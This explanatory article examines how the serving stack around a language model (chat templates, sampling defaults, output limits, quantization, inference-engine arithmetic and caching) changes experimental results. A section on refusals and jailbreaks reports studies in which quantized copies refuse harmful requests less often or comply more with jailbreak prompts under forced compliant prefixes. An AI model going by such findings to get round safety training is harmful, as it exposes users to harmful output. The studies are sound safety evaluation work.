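# How the Serving Stack Changes Experimental Results on the Same AI Model

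## The software between a model's weights and its answer

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a recipe for the arithmetic that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. To get an answer from the model, somebody has to load the weights onto suitable hardware, put the question into the format used in training, run the arithmetic many times, pick words from the results and send them back to the user or experimenter. The serving stack is all the hardware, software and settings that do this work.

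Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek R1 or Qwen3, and build a serving stack for it. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude, is available only through services that its developer runs or licenses. A provider is a company that runs models and sells access to them, and an endpoint is one provider's running service for one named model. A router, such as OpenRouter, offers a single programming interface (API) and passes each request to one of several providers. Two people who use "the same model" may therefore reach it through different access surfaces: a consumer app, the developer's API, a cloud reseller, a router or their own machines.

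Researchers usually report the model's name and little about the serving stack, even though the stack can change their results. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) repeatedly tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set, keeping the prompts and scoring the same and changing only the maximum answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. At 256 tokens, a more plausible setting than eight, it scored 51.55% because 59.2% of its answers hit the limit before they were finished. Safety research has a similar problem, as a finding about DeepSeek R1's reasoning changed with the provider.

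### One request, step by step

A researcher might ask a model about the weather in San Francisco and offer it a tool, a function named get_weather that accepts a city and returns a report. Her program sends a description of the tool and a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant). A message with the system role is called a system prompt and contains instructions that come before the user's message.

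When a request to Anthropic's API contains tools, the API adds its own system prompt to the researcher's instructions. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, this addition takes 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and 313 for the older Claude Opus 4.1, and a request without tools gets none. An experiment that compares Claude with and without a tool on this API therefore changes both the tool and the system prompt.

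A model continues a single sequence of tokens, so the chat template converts the list of messages into one. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, gives an example for a small model named Zephyr-7B. The template writes a marker for the system role, an instruction to talk like a pirate, an end marker, a marker for the user role, the user's question, and a marker for the assistant role with nothing after it. This last marker signals the start of a reply. Without it, the model may continue the user's message. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct descend from the same base model but use different markers, so a template that suits one will format prompts incorrectly for the other. Tool definitions also go through the template, as Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains. A researcher running a model on her own hardware can supply the template and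 have the server return the finished prompt for inspection, using an option described in vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*.

The sequence then reaches the inference engine, which Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) define in *The Silent Hyperparameter* as standalone software that can load a transformer-based model (the usual design of language models) and generate completions. They counted 200 such systems in January 2026 and sorted them by how much control the user keeps: 121 that users run themselves, 51 managed platforms and 28 aggregators or routers. The engine may use quantization, which means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits than the released version has. It may also change the prompt. When Pape and colleagues applied the chat template themselves and set the engine Ollama to accept raw text, Ollama still added an extra start-of-sequence token at the front.

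The engine computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. It chooses one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Each choice depends on all the earlier ones, so one different token near the beginning can lead to a completely different answer.

The choice of the token is called sampling, and several settings govern it. Temperature, T, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If z_i is the logit of token i, then its probability is

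p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first token to 87% and lowers the third to less than 2%. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so engines take the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the first two tokens reach 91%, so the third cannot occur.

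A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, usually by dividing a positive logit by a constant. This can change an answer even under greedy decoding. With a penalty of 1.1, a repeated token's logit of 2.0 falls to 1.82, below another token at 1.9. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama applied a penalty of 1.1 by default, and a researcher who had set only the temperature would not know it. vLLM's server takes its default sampling settings from a configuration file in the model's repository unless the operator turns this off. A request that omits the temperature may therefore run at different temperatures on different servers.

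These settings sometimes make little difference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs independent benchmarks, compared four public programs for running the science test GPQA-Diamond. Their default temperatures were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and only some used a system message. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, average scores were between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant.

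Experimenters cannot set the temperature on some closed models. LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many models through one interface, notes that OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that include a temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, a temperature or top-p sent to that model has no effect. A researcher will notice a rejected request, but if her setting is silently ignored, she may report that she ran an experiment at temperature zero when she did not.

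The last setting is the output limit, which the experimenter chooses up to a ceiling fixed by someone else, such as the 128,000 tokens listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation. Epoch AI found that some providers' real ceiling was lower than the advertised one, so answers were cut off before they reached the limit set in the request. A low limit most affects models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the reasoning counts towards it. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all of them, the average answer length was zero, and accuracy was 8.4%.

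When a model calls the weather tool, it writes the request as text, in a notation that differs between models. Some write a JSON object, and others write something like a line of Python. The tool-call parser finds the request in the text and converts it into data that a program can act on. vLLM's *Tool Calling* explains that whoever starts the server selects the parser, and that in automatic mode nothing forces the model's arguments into the declared format. OpenAI's API has a "strict" setting that does force them. vLLM accepts this setting but ignores it, so the same request guarantees the format of the arguments only on OpenAI's API. With Claude, the API returns a structured call and the researcher's own program runs the function, but Anthropic also runs certain other tools itself, such as web search.

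A content filter may stop a request before it reaches the model, or stop or alter the answer afterwards. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, which may block requests under its own content policy. A block like this is not direct evidence about the model, but a script that stores only answers may count it as a failed task or, in a safety experiment, as a refusal.

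Experimenters control fewer of these steps as they move from their own machines towards a consumer app. The table shows who usually controls each step. Using a router adds another party to the column for hosted models, and using a cloud reseller adds another to the column for closed models.

| Step | Own hardware | Hosted open-weight model | Closed model's API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
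| Weights and their precision | Experimenter | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| Messages and tool definitions | Experimenter | Experimenter | Experimenter; developer for its own tools | User writes the message; developer chooses the tools |
| System prompt | Experimenter | Experimenter; provider may add text | Experimenter; developer may add text | Developer, with the user's saved preferences |
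| Chat template and engine | Experimenter | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| Sampling settings | Experimenter | Experimenter, where the provider supports them | Experimenter, for those that remain open | Developer |
| Output limit | Experimenter, up to the model's capacity | Experimenter, under the provider's ceiling | Experimenter, under the developer's ceiling | Developer |
| Tool-call parser | Experimenter | Provider | Developer | Developer |
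| Content filter | None unless the experimenter adds one | Provider | Developer | Developer |

### What a model name leaves open

A name such as "DeepSeek" or "Qwen3" can refer to a checkpoint, a named variant or a family. A checkpoint is one exact set of trained parameters, and Verma counts a particular revision or a quantized copy as a separate checkpoint. A named variant is what a catalogue lists, such as an instruction-tuned version, a "thinking" version or a dated release like DeepSeek-R1-0528. A family includes all the related variants. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, ask for different evidence at each level. They require evidence about the exact released weights for a claim about a checkpoint, and treat families as suitable only for summaries. Their summary figures combine DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in a single bar, which is acceptable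 for counting requests but would be unsuitable for a study of reasoning, since R1 is a reasoning model and V3 is not.

A provider's label does not settle which checkpoint is running. The provider may have quantized or fine-tuned the model, added a safety layer, rewritten prompts, changed the sampling defaults or sent the request to a related variant, and the name in the catalogue stays as it was. Li and colleagues therefore define what a customer actually uses as a service object, a tuple of eight elements:

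S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here v is the label of the variant or checkpoint, p is the provider, and π is the protocol, meaning the form of request and response that the endpoint supports. W is the context policy, which sets how much text the endpoint can take in. C is the price schedule, L is the distribution of delays and speeds, R is the reliability of the service and the ease of recovering from its errors, and t is the time of measurement. Under this definition, changing any element makes it a different service, even if v stays the same. Several members of the team work for AI Ping, the routing service that supplied their data, and a router benefits when providers differ, but the definition does not depend on the data.

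Speed, reliability and price, which look like a buyer's concerns, can also affect an experiment's results. A slow endpoint may exceed the time limit in the researcher's script. Li and colleagues saw providers report success but return an empty body or an error message instead of an answer, and careless code will score either one as the model's answer. Price is harder to connect with behaviour, though a router may use it to choose the provider.

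The tuple is still too coarse for an experimenter. It has no separate entries for quantization, the chat template, added system prompts or sampling defaults, and v is only a label. Two endpoints could match on every entry an outsider can fill in and still answer differently.

### When the stack becomes a confounder

These effects need not spoil a comparison if both sides use the same stack. If the stacks differ, they can become a confounder, a factor that differs between the groups being compared and also affects the outcome, so that its effect is mistaken for the effect of the treatment.

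Imagine that a researcher wants to know whether a new instruction makes Qwen3-8B worse at mathematics. She takes the baseline from an endpoint, A, that allows answers of 1,024 tokens. A week later she runs the new instruction, and her router sends the requests to another endpoint, B, that cuts answers off at 256. Suppose that the instruction in fact does nothing. On Verma's figures she would still see accuracy fall from 93.18% to 51.55%, and she would blame the instruction for a loss of more than 41 percentage points. If Y is the average score, what she has measured is

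Y(new, B) − Y(old, A) = [Y(new, B) − Y(old, B)] + [Y(old, B) − Y(old, A)]

The first bracket is the effect of the instruction on endpoint B, and the second is the difference between the endpoints. To separate them, she would have to run the old instruction on B or the new one on A, because adding more questions won't do it. Even then, the result is specific to the stack she tested, since an instruction may work with one chat template and be dropped by another.

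### Weights, endpoint or product

Whether a difference counts as a confounder depends on what the claim is about. Zhu and colleagues use the term "candidate boundary" for the line a researcher declares around the components being tested. Everything outside it must stay fixed or vary according to a plan announced beforehand. They draw this boundary for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools, and distinguish a model inside a reference set-up from a complete system. For experiments on language models in general, it helps to distinguish the weights, an endpoint and a product.

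Claims about what a model learned in training are about its weights, not the template, engine or filter. Because the weights can't produce an answer without some stack, the researcher needs a reference deployment, a trusted way of running the model, and her result applies first to that deployment. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers can fairly compare two wings without a guarantee of how either will fly in other conditions. If the result holds on several well-configured stacks, there is a stronger case for attributing it to the weights.

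A claim about an endpoint describes what one provider's service did during a stated period. Quantization and a faulty template are part of that service, so a researcher who corrected for them would be measuring something else. Such claims go out of date because the provider can change the service without notice. During an experiment, researchers usually guard against such changes by pinning, which means fixing the provider, model version and settings and turning off automatic substitutes.

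An experiment on a product such as a chat app also tests the app's system prompt, filters, search tools and memory. Memory alone can determine the outcome of a long conversation, because the software controls which earlier remarks the model receives again.

If an app refuses a request for instructions to build a weapon, the refusal is a complete result for a study of the app, because the user did not get the instructions. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the weights were public, because the refusal may have come from a filter or a system prompt that people who download the weights would not have to use.

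## Lower numerical precision

Most developers train language models with 16 bits per weight, usually in the BF16 format. A model with 70 billion weights then fills about 140 gigabytes, too much for a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU). Providers save memory, time and money by quantizing models, which means rounding the weights so that each takes fewer bits. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) found in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* that a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 405B reached speeds on four GPUs that the BF16 version needed sixteen to reach. But the rounding also changes the model's arithmetic and sometimes its answers.

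### Scale, rounding and reconstruction

Quantization replaces each weight with a small integer and keeps one extra number, the scale, for converting the integers back. Suppose that four weights are 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 0.03. Four bits can represent sixteen integers, and the symmetric method uses the fifteen from −7 to 7. The largest weight, ignoring its sign, is 0.50, so the scale is

s = 0.50 / 7 ≈ 0.0714

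Quantization divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to get the stored integer. When the model runs, the engine multiplies the integer by the scale to reconstruct an approximate weight.

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Reconstructed weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.143 | +0.023 |
| −0.50 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 4.34 | 4 | 0.286 | −0.024 |
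| 0.03 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | −0.030 |

A language model's basic operation is multiplying weights by inputs and adding the results. If all four inputs are 1, the original weights give −0.040 and the reconstructed ones give −0.071. A model performs billions of such sums for each token, and the errors slightly change the final logits. The model usually still picks the same token, but when two candidates have close logits, it may pick the other one and continue the answer differently.

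Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, give the general formula:

q = clip(round(x / s) + z, q_min, q_max)  and  x̂ = s · (q − z)

Here x is the original weight, q is the stored integer and x̂ is the reconstructed weight. The zero point, z, shifts the range for weights that are not centred on zero, and clipping moves any value outside the range to the nearest end. In the example, z is 0 and no value falls outside the range.

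One large weight can make rounding less accurate for the other weights that share its scale. If the second weight were −5.0, the scale would be 0.714 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Most methods therefore divide the weights into groups, often of 32, 64 or 128, and give each group its own scale. The scales also take up space, so the "4-bit" models tested in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) used 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5.0 with groups of 32.

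### Which numbers, and in what format

An engine can quantize the weights, the activations or the attention cache. The weights don't change between requests, so whoever prepares the model can round them once, carefully. Activations, the intermediate results the model computes for each token, are harder to round because a few can be up to 100 times larger than the average, and because the engine has to choose their scales as it runs or estimate them beforehand. The attention cache (or KV cache) stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the engine doesn't have to recompute them. It grows with the length of the text, and any errors in it affect the computation of later tokens. Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations and W8A8 for 8 bits in both, but these labels don't specify the precision of the cache.

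INT8 and INT4 store integers, so their values are evenly spaced, as in the example. FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats, which use some bits for an exponent, so their values are closer together near zero. In the usual FP4 layout, the possible magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by a scale. With a scale of 0.50/6, the four weights become 0.125, −0.500, 0.333 and 0.042. A third method spreads sixteen integer levels evenly from the smallest weight to the largest. All three methods use four bits per weight, but the original sum of −0.040 becomes −0.071 with the method in the example, 0 with FP4 and −0.056 with the third method.

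### Why the number of bits says little

The simplest way to quantize a trained model is to round each weight to the nearest available value. GPTQ chooses the rounded weights so that each layer's output on some sample text stays close to the original. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most and protects them from rounding error. The choice of sample can greatly affect both accuracy and output length. When Lian and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize the reasoning model Qwen3-4B to three bits, the model averaged 28% accuracy if the sample was Wikipedia text and 65% if it was the model's own reasoning about mathematics. The version quantized with Wikipedia text also wrote an average of 30,000 tokens of reasoning per question, compared with 12,000 for the other version.

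The conversion method also matters at eight bits. An earlier study found that the INT8 version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 10 points below the FP8 version on a set of difficult benchmarks. Kurtić and colleagues tuned the INT8 conversion and reduced the gap to 0.7 points.

Some developers prepare a model for low precision with quantization-aware training, in which the training program rounds the weights when it measures the model's errors, so that the weights settle at values that work after rounding. DeepSeek trained its V4 Flash model for FP4 this way, according to the blog post *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, whereas Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in FP8 and other companies converted it to FP4 afterwards. An FP4 endpoint for V4 Flash can therefore run the model much as its developer intended, while an FP4 endpoint for GLM-5.2 runs another company's approximation of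 the model. Lian and colleagues also tried a quantization-aware method on Qwen3-4B. The resulting model reached 68% accuracy with 9,500 tokens of reasoning, compared with 73% and 8,500 tokens for the original. It was more accurate and used fewer tokens than any of the three-bit GPTQ versions they had made with different sample texts.

Two endpoints with the same FP8 label may also differ in what they round and how. In the FP8 recipe of Kurtić and colleagues, each output channel of a weight matrix has its own scale, and the engine computes a new activation scale for every token. Another FP8 endpoint could use one scale for a whole matrix, fix the activation scales in advance, leave the activations at 16 bits, or round the attention cache too. Some hosts do not disclose their precision at all.

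### How little careful quantization can cost

The best evidence that quantization can be nearly harmless comes from Kurtić and colleagues, who ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They compared BF16 with FP8 and INT8 for weights and activations, and with INT4 for weights alone. They tuned the conversions on one set of benchmarks, then tested them on a harder set and on programming, chat and long documents.

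On the first collection, the 8-bit models kept 99.75% of the BF16 score on average and the 4-bit models kept 99.36%. On the harder collection, every version kept at least 96%; the smallest model at INT4 lost the most, falling from 27.6 to 26.5. FP8 was usually within the margin of error.

The team also tested six reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Llama and Qwen models on R1's outputs. Each model answered every question 20 times. The FP8 versions all kept at least 99% of the original models' scores. The score of the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights, dropped from 50.0 to 46.8 at INT4.

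These results suggest that 8-bit precision alone is unlikely to cause a large drop in accuracy. A particular endpoint could still lose accuracy, because its provider might not take the same precautions as the team. The 70B model lost noticeable accuracy at INT8 until the team added a step that shifts some of the quantization difficulty from the activations to the weights. They also left the attention cache unquantized.

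The quantized models scored similarly to the originals, but their answers were worded differently, although the meaning was usually close. With greedy decoding, the word overlap between each quantized model's answers and the original's averaged about 0.7 for the two larger models and 0.62 for the smallest, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap.

### Longer reasoning and different mistakes

Accuracy also leaves out how much a model writes before it answers. Lian and colleagues compared BF16 with several 4-bit and 3-bit conversions on six reasoning benchmarks, at temperature zero, and measured the change in average reasoning length:

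inflation = (L_quantized − L_BF16) / L_BF16

At four bits, the average increase in output length for both Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-30B ranged from about 4% with the best method to 43% with plain rounding. With plain rounding, Qwen3-30B scored 75.6% on the reasoning benchmarks, slightly above the original's 74.8%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the change. At three bits, Qwen3-4B wrote almost four times as much with one method. Much of the extra text repeated earlier steps or checked them again.

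The benchmarks had only 100 questions each, or 30 for the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, and reasoning became shorter in a few of the comparisons. A difference of a few per cent on one benchmark at four bits could therefore be sampling noise, but the increase in reasoning length at three bits is far too large and consistent to be explained that way.

When quantization lengthens a model's reasoning, the output limit can lower its score by cutting off more answers. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B averaged 21,307 reasoning tokens in BF16 and 24,388 after 4-bit GPTQ, so a limit near those lengths would affect the quantized model more. Asking the model to be brief is an unreliable fix. On a programming benchmark, an instruction not to restate things shortened the 4-bit model's reasoning by 30% but lowered its accuracy from 90% to 81%.

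The blog post on quantized endpoints looked for the same effect in paid services. Its tests compared Z.AI's own FP8 endpoint for GLM-5.2 with FP4 endpoints from DeepInfra and Parasail on 30 hard mathematics problems, each run three times. Z.AI's endpoint succeeded in 88 of 90 attempts, and the others succeeded in 82 and 85. DeepInfra's listed price was 32% lower than Z.AI's, but each solved problem cost 11% more. Parasail listed the same price as Z.AI, and each solved problem cost 40% more.

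Most of Parasail's extra cost came from two answers that reached the 65,536-token limit without a result. DeepInfra had three such answers and Z.AI had none, but the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding these, typical answers from the FP4 endpoints were 6% to 7% longer, though only DeepInfra's increase was clearly distinguishable from zero. On V4 Flash, which DeepSeek trained for FP4, the typical answer length at two FP4 endpoints was within 3.5% of DeepSeek's own.

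The choice of problems favoured Z.AI, because the tests used only problems that its endpoint had solved once before. In that screening, the endpoint produced runaway output on 4 of 45 candidates. The hosts may also have differed in their engines and settings. DeepInfra served both models, so a general fault at that host is a less likely explanation. However, the V4 Flash comparison is too small to show that training for FP4 prevents the problem.

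Quantization may also change the kind of mistake a model makes. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) used another model to classify 30,000 answers from five models at 32, 16 and 4 bits. Accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 points. But the share of Llama 3.2-3B's wrong answers that skipped necessary steps rose from 44% at 32 bits to 78% at 4 bits, while the share in which one early error spread through otherwise sound reasoning fell from 15.8% to 0.2%.

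The change in skipped steps is better supported than the change in spreading errors. A second model checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 81% of those for skipped steps but none of the 36 for spreading errors. The paper also reports that Llama 3.1-8B gave correct answers with incomplete reasoning less often, and presents this as an effect of 4-bit quantization. However, nearly all of the drop had already occurred at 16 bits, where the rate fell from 29.9% to 13.8%, compared with 13.6% at 4 bits.

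### Stable averages and changed answers

A quantized model can keep its score while getting different questions right. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) credits Dutta and colleagues with showing this in 2024, and *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports the same pattern. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), two quantization methods with the same number of bits produced copies of Qwen2.5-7B whose GSM8K scores differed by only 0.58 points, but 17.7% of the problems were solved by only one of the two copies. About 9.1% must have been solved only by one copy and 8.6% only by the other, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the scores.

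These changes add noise but little bias to an average. They matter more to an experimenter who studies individual answers, for example by selecting the prompts on which a model misbehaved and looking for the cause. Quantization can also make an answer more sensitive to other parts of the stack, such as whether the engine reuses its cache or recomputes it, though *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) detected no net effect of that choice on accuracy.

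Safety labels are just as unstable. Kaya compared 8-bit copies of three small chat models with their BF16 originals, forcing each reply to begin with a few compliant words. Between 3% and 10% of the prompts changed label, depending on the model, but the overall rate of harmful answers did not change significantly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, searched for prompts that a model refuses at one precision and answers at another. They usually found one, which shows that such prompts exist but not that they are common.

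### Refusals and jailbreaks

Studies disagree about the size and even the direction of quantization's effect on model safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the most alarming results. The study covered six models of up to about 7 billion weights in 51 combinations of model and format, measuring the quality of their ordinary answers and how often they refused harmful requests. In 7 of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. A second AI judge did not overturn any of these cases. None of the copies in llama.cpp's formats from Q8_0 (8 bits) down to Q4_K_M (about 4 to 5 bits) changed its judged refusal rate by more than 3 points.

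Kaya found smaller effects in both directions. He registered his main tests in advance and used 4-bit copies made with MLX, a library for Apple computers. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. It complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) in BF16 and 34.8% at four bits, and it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe, but only when Kaya forced its reply to begin with eight compliant tokens. Its rate of harmful continuations then rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, according to an AI judge. By Kaya's own labels, the rise was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. His estimate was higher partly because he counted replies that had begun to comply when they reached the 128-token limit. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

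Both studies include Llama-3.2-3B, so the conflict is not only a matter of different models.

| 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B | Prompts | Change from the original | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | Direct harmful requests | Refuses 22.7 points less often | Kadadekar |
| GPTQ | Direct harmful requests | Refuses 20.9 points less often | Kadadekar |
| MLX default | Jailbreaks | Complies 10.3 points less often | Kaya |
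| MXFP4, an FP4 format | Jailbreaks | Complies 16.0 points less often | Kaya |

The prompts, quantization methods and judges all differ, and the engines may too, so the table does not show the cause. Another experiment by Kaya makes it plausible that the quantization method is part of the cause. He took the rounding errors of the 4-bit copies and shuffled them among the weights, or replaced them with random errors of the same size. On average, the shuffled and random errors had almost no effect on safety. When he reversed the sign of the real errors, the estimated effect reversed too, and when he scaled them up or down, the effect grew or shrank roughly in proportion. The pattern of the rounding errors therefore matters more than their size, and two 4-bit methods can move the same model in opposite directions. Q4_K_M had little effect in both Kaya's and Kadadekar's studies.

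*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports mixed results for Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts per test. The original complied with 44 unsafe requests and the INT4 version with 57, a difference that chance could explain. The AWQ version complied with only 33. On a test of requests to deceive, the original complied with 128 and the INT4 version with 161, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

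The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B's compliance rose from 57% to 78% at INT4, but this may overstate the loss of safety, because 42% of its replies were repetitive nonsense, compared with 3% for the original model. When asked for an insult, for example, it produced a loop of sentences about "insinuating". An AI judge may count such a reply as compliance because it contains no refusal, even though it doesn't give the user what they asked for.

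All the models in these three safety studies have about 7 billion weights or fewer, while providers mostly sell access to much larger ones. Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy in the tests by Kurtić and Lian and their colleagues. This is only weak evidence that their refusals would survive too, because Kadadekar found models that refused much less often even though their text quality had held up.

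## Inference engines, their defaults and their arithmetic

Two inference engines can load the same weights at the same precision, receive the same prompt and still produce different answers. This is partly because they have different default settings, which a researcher can usually change once she knows about them. The engines also add up the same numbers in different orders, and because the computer rounds along the way, the order can change the result.

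### Why the order of addition matters

In ordinary arithmetic, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Floating-point arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, because the computer rounds after every step. Between 2,048 and 4,096, the 16-bit format FP16 can represent only even numbers, so

(2048 + 0.6) + 0.6 = 2048

2048 + (0.6 + 0.6) = 2050

In the first sum, 2048.6 rounds down to 2048 both times, so the small numbers are lost. In the second, the small numbers add up to 1.2 before the large number is added, and the result, 2049.2, rounds up to 2050. BF16 is coarser still, with steps of 16 in this range, while the 32-bit format FP32 has steps smaller than a thousandth.

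A GPU speeds up the model's long sums by dividing each one into pieces, adding the pieces in parallel and combining the results. The small programs that do this, called kernels, divide the sums in different ways, so the order of addition varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that this order can change the total. It takes eight numbers whose true total is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, all close to zero.

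### From a rounding difference to a different answer

Like the rounding errors of quantization, these differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) gives an example in which a model chose between "know" and "have". In the first run, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In the second, they were 46.64% and 46.65%. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and each answer continued from the chosen word.

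*Same Request, Different Answer* compares two ways of computing the same prompt on a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which gives an idea of how close the top two tokens must be for the choice between them to change. The chosen token changed at 2 of the 3 positions where the top two logits were less than 0.01 apart, and at 22 of the 90 where the gap was between 0.1 and 0.3. It never changed at the 8,038 positions with a gap above 3, where the top token is at least 20 times as likely as the next.

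Longer answers give the model more chances to reach a near-tie, which is why reasoning models are the least repeatable. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of changing, a 300-token answer would have a 3% chance of diverging somewhere, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would have a 63% chance. Real tokens are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

### Temperature zero on a shared server

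On a shared server, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The kernels that compute its logits almost never depend on which GPU core finishes first, contrary to the usual explanation that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and so make the order of additions unpredictable. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

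To use the GPU efficiently, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. For a small batch, the fastest kernel may split each sum across several cores, while for a large one it may give each core whole sums. Other customers' requests can therefore change how the additions for a researcher's prompt are grouped, although no information passes between the requests.

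The company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. This is strong evidence that changes in the order of addition caused the differences, but one prompt is little evidence of how often answers diverge in general. When Verma repeated his own test, even the number of batch-dependent changes varied.

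Customers of closed models have the same problem. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs at temperature zero.

### The server's earlier work

Prefix caching can change a model's answers to the same prompt even when a researcher has the server to herself. If a prompt begins with text that the engine has recently processed, the engine reuses the stored results for that part and computes only the rest. It then processes fewer tokens at once, which can change the order in which it adds numbers.

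*Same Request, Different Answer* separated this effect from batching by sending requests one at a time, with greedy decoding, on 80 multi-turn tool-use tasks. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability on both llama.cpp and vLLM. Turning caching on changed the course of 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the engine, model and precision. For the two models that vLLM ran at 16 bits, the figures were 54% and 63%.

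llama.cpp also keeps a second cache of whole conversations, which is on by default. With a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B, two consecutive runs of the same tasks differed in 31 of 80 cases when this cache was on and in one case when it was off. The server was still deterministic, in the sense that restoring the cache restored the answers. But the cache's contents are not part of the request, so a script that records only prompts and settings can't reproduce the run.

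### Twelve ways to run the same test

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such details can change a benchmark score. They ran four models on vLLM with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, which varied the GPU type (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). Two of the models were reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems.

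| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation", which understates the spread. The figure is a standard deviation of 9.15 points across twelve scores, so the best and worst must be more than 17 points apart. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

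The averages on MATH500 were stable, but the text of the answers changed a great deal. In BF16, more than 90% of the 7B distilled model's answers differed somewhere in the text between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME, the length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16, so researchers studying how long models reason could mistake the effect of a hardware change for a result. For Qwen2.5 7B, which doesn't write long reasoning, the average standard deviation was 211 tokens.

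Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to how parallel threads are scheduled, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects. Their measurements are valid whichever explanation is right, because they deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware. The 7B model's token probabilities varied more on four GPUs than on two, and slightly more on A100 GPUs than on L40S GPUs.

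The effect may be negligible for short answers. *Dating the Model* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and found that batch size, precision and GPU type each changed its accuracy less than the date in the system prompt did. Varying the date gave scores a standard deviation of only 0.78% of the average score.

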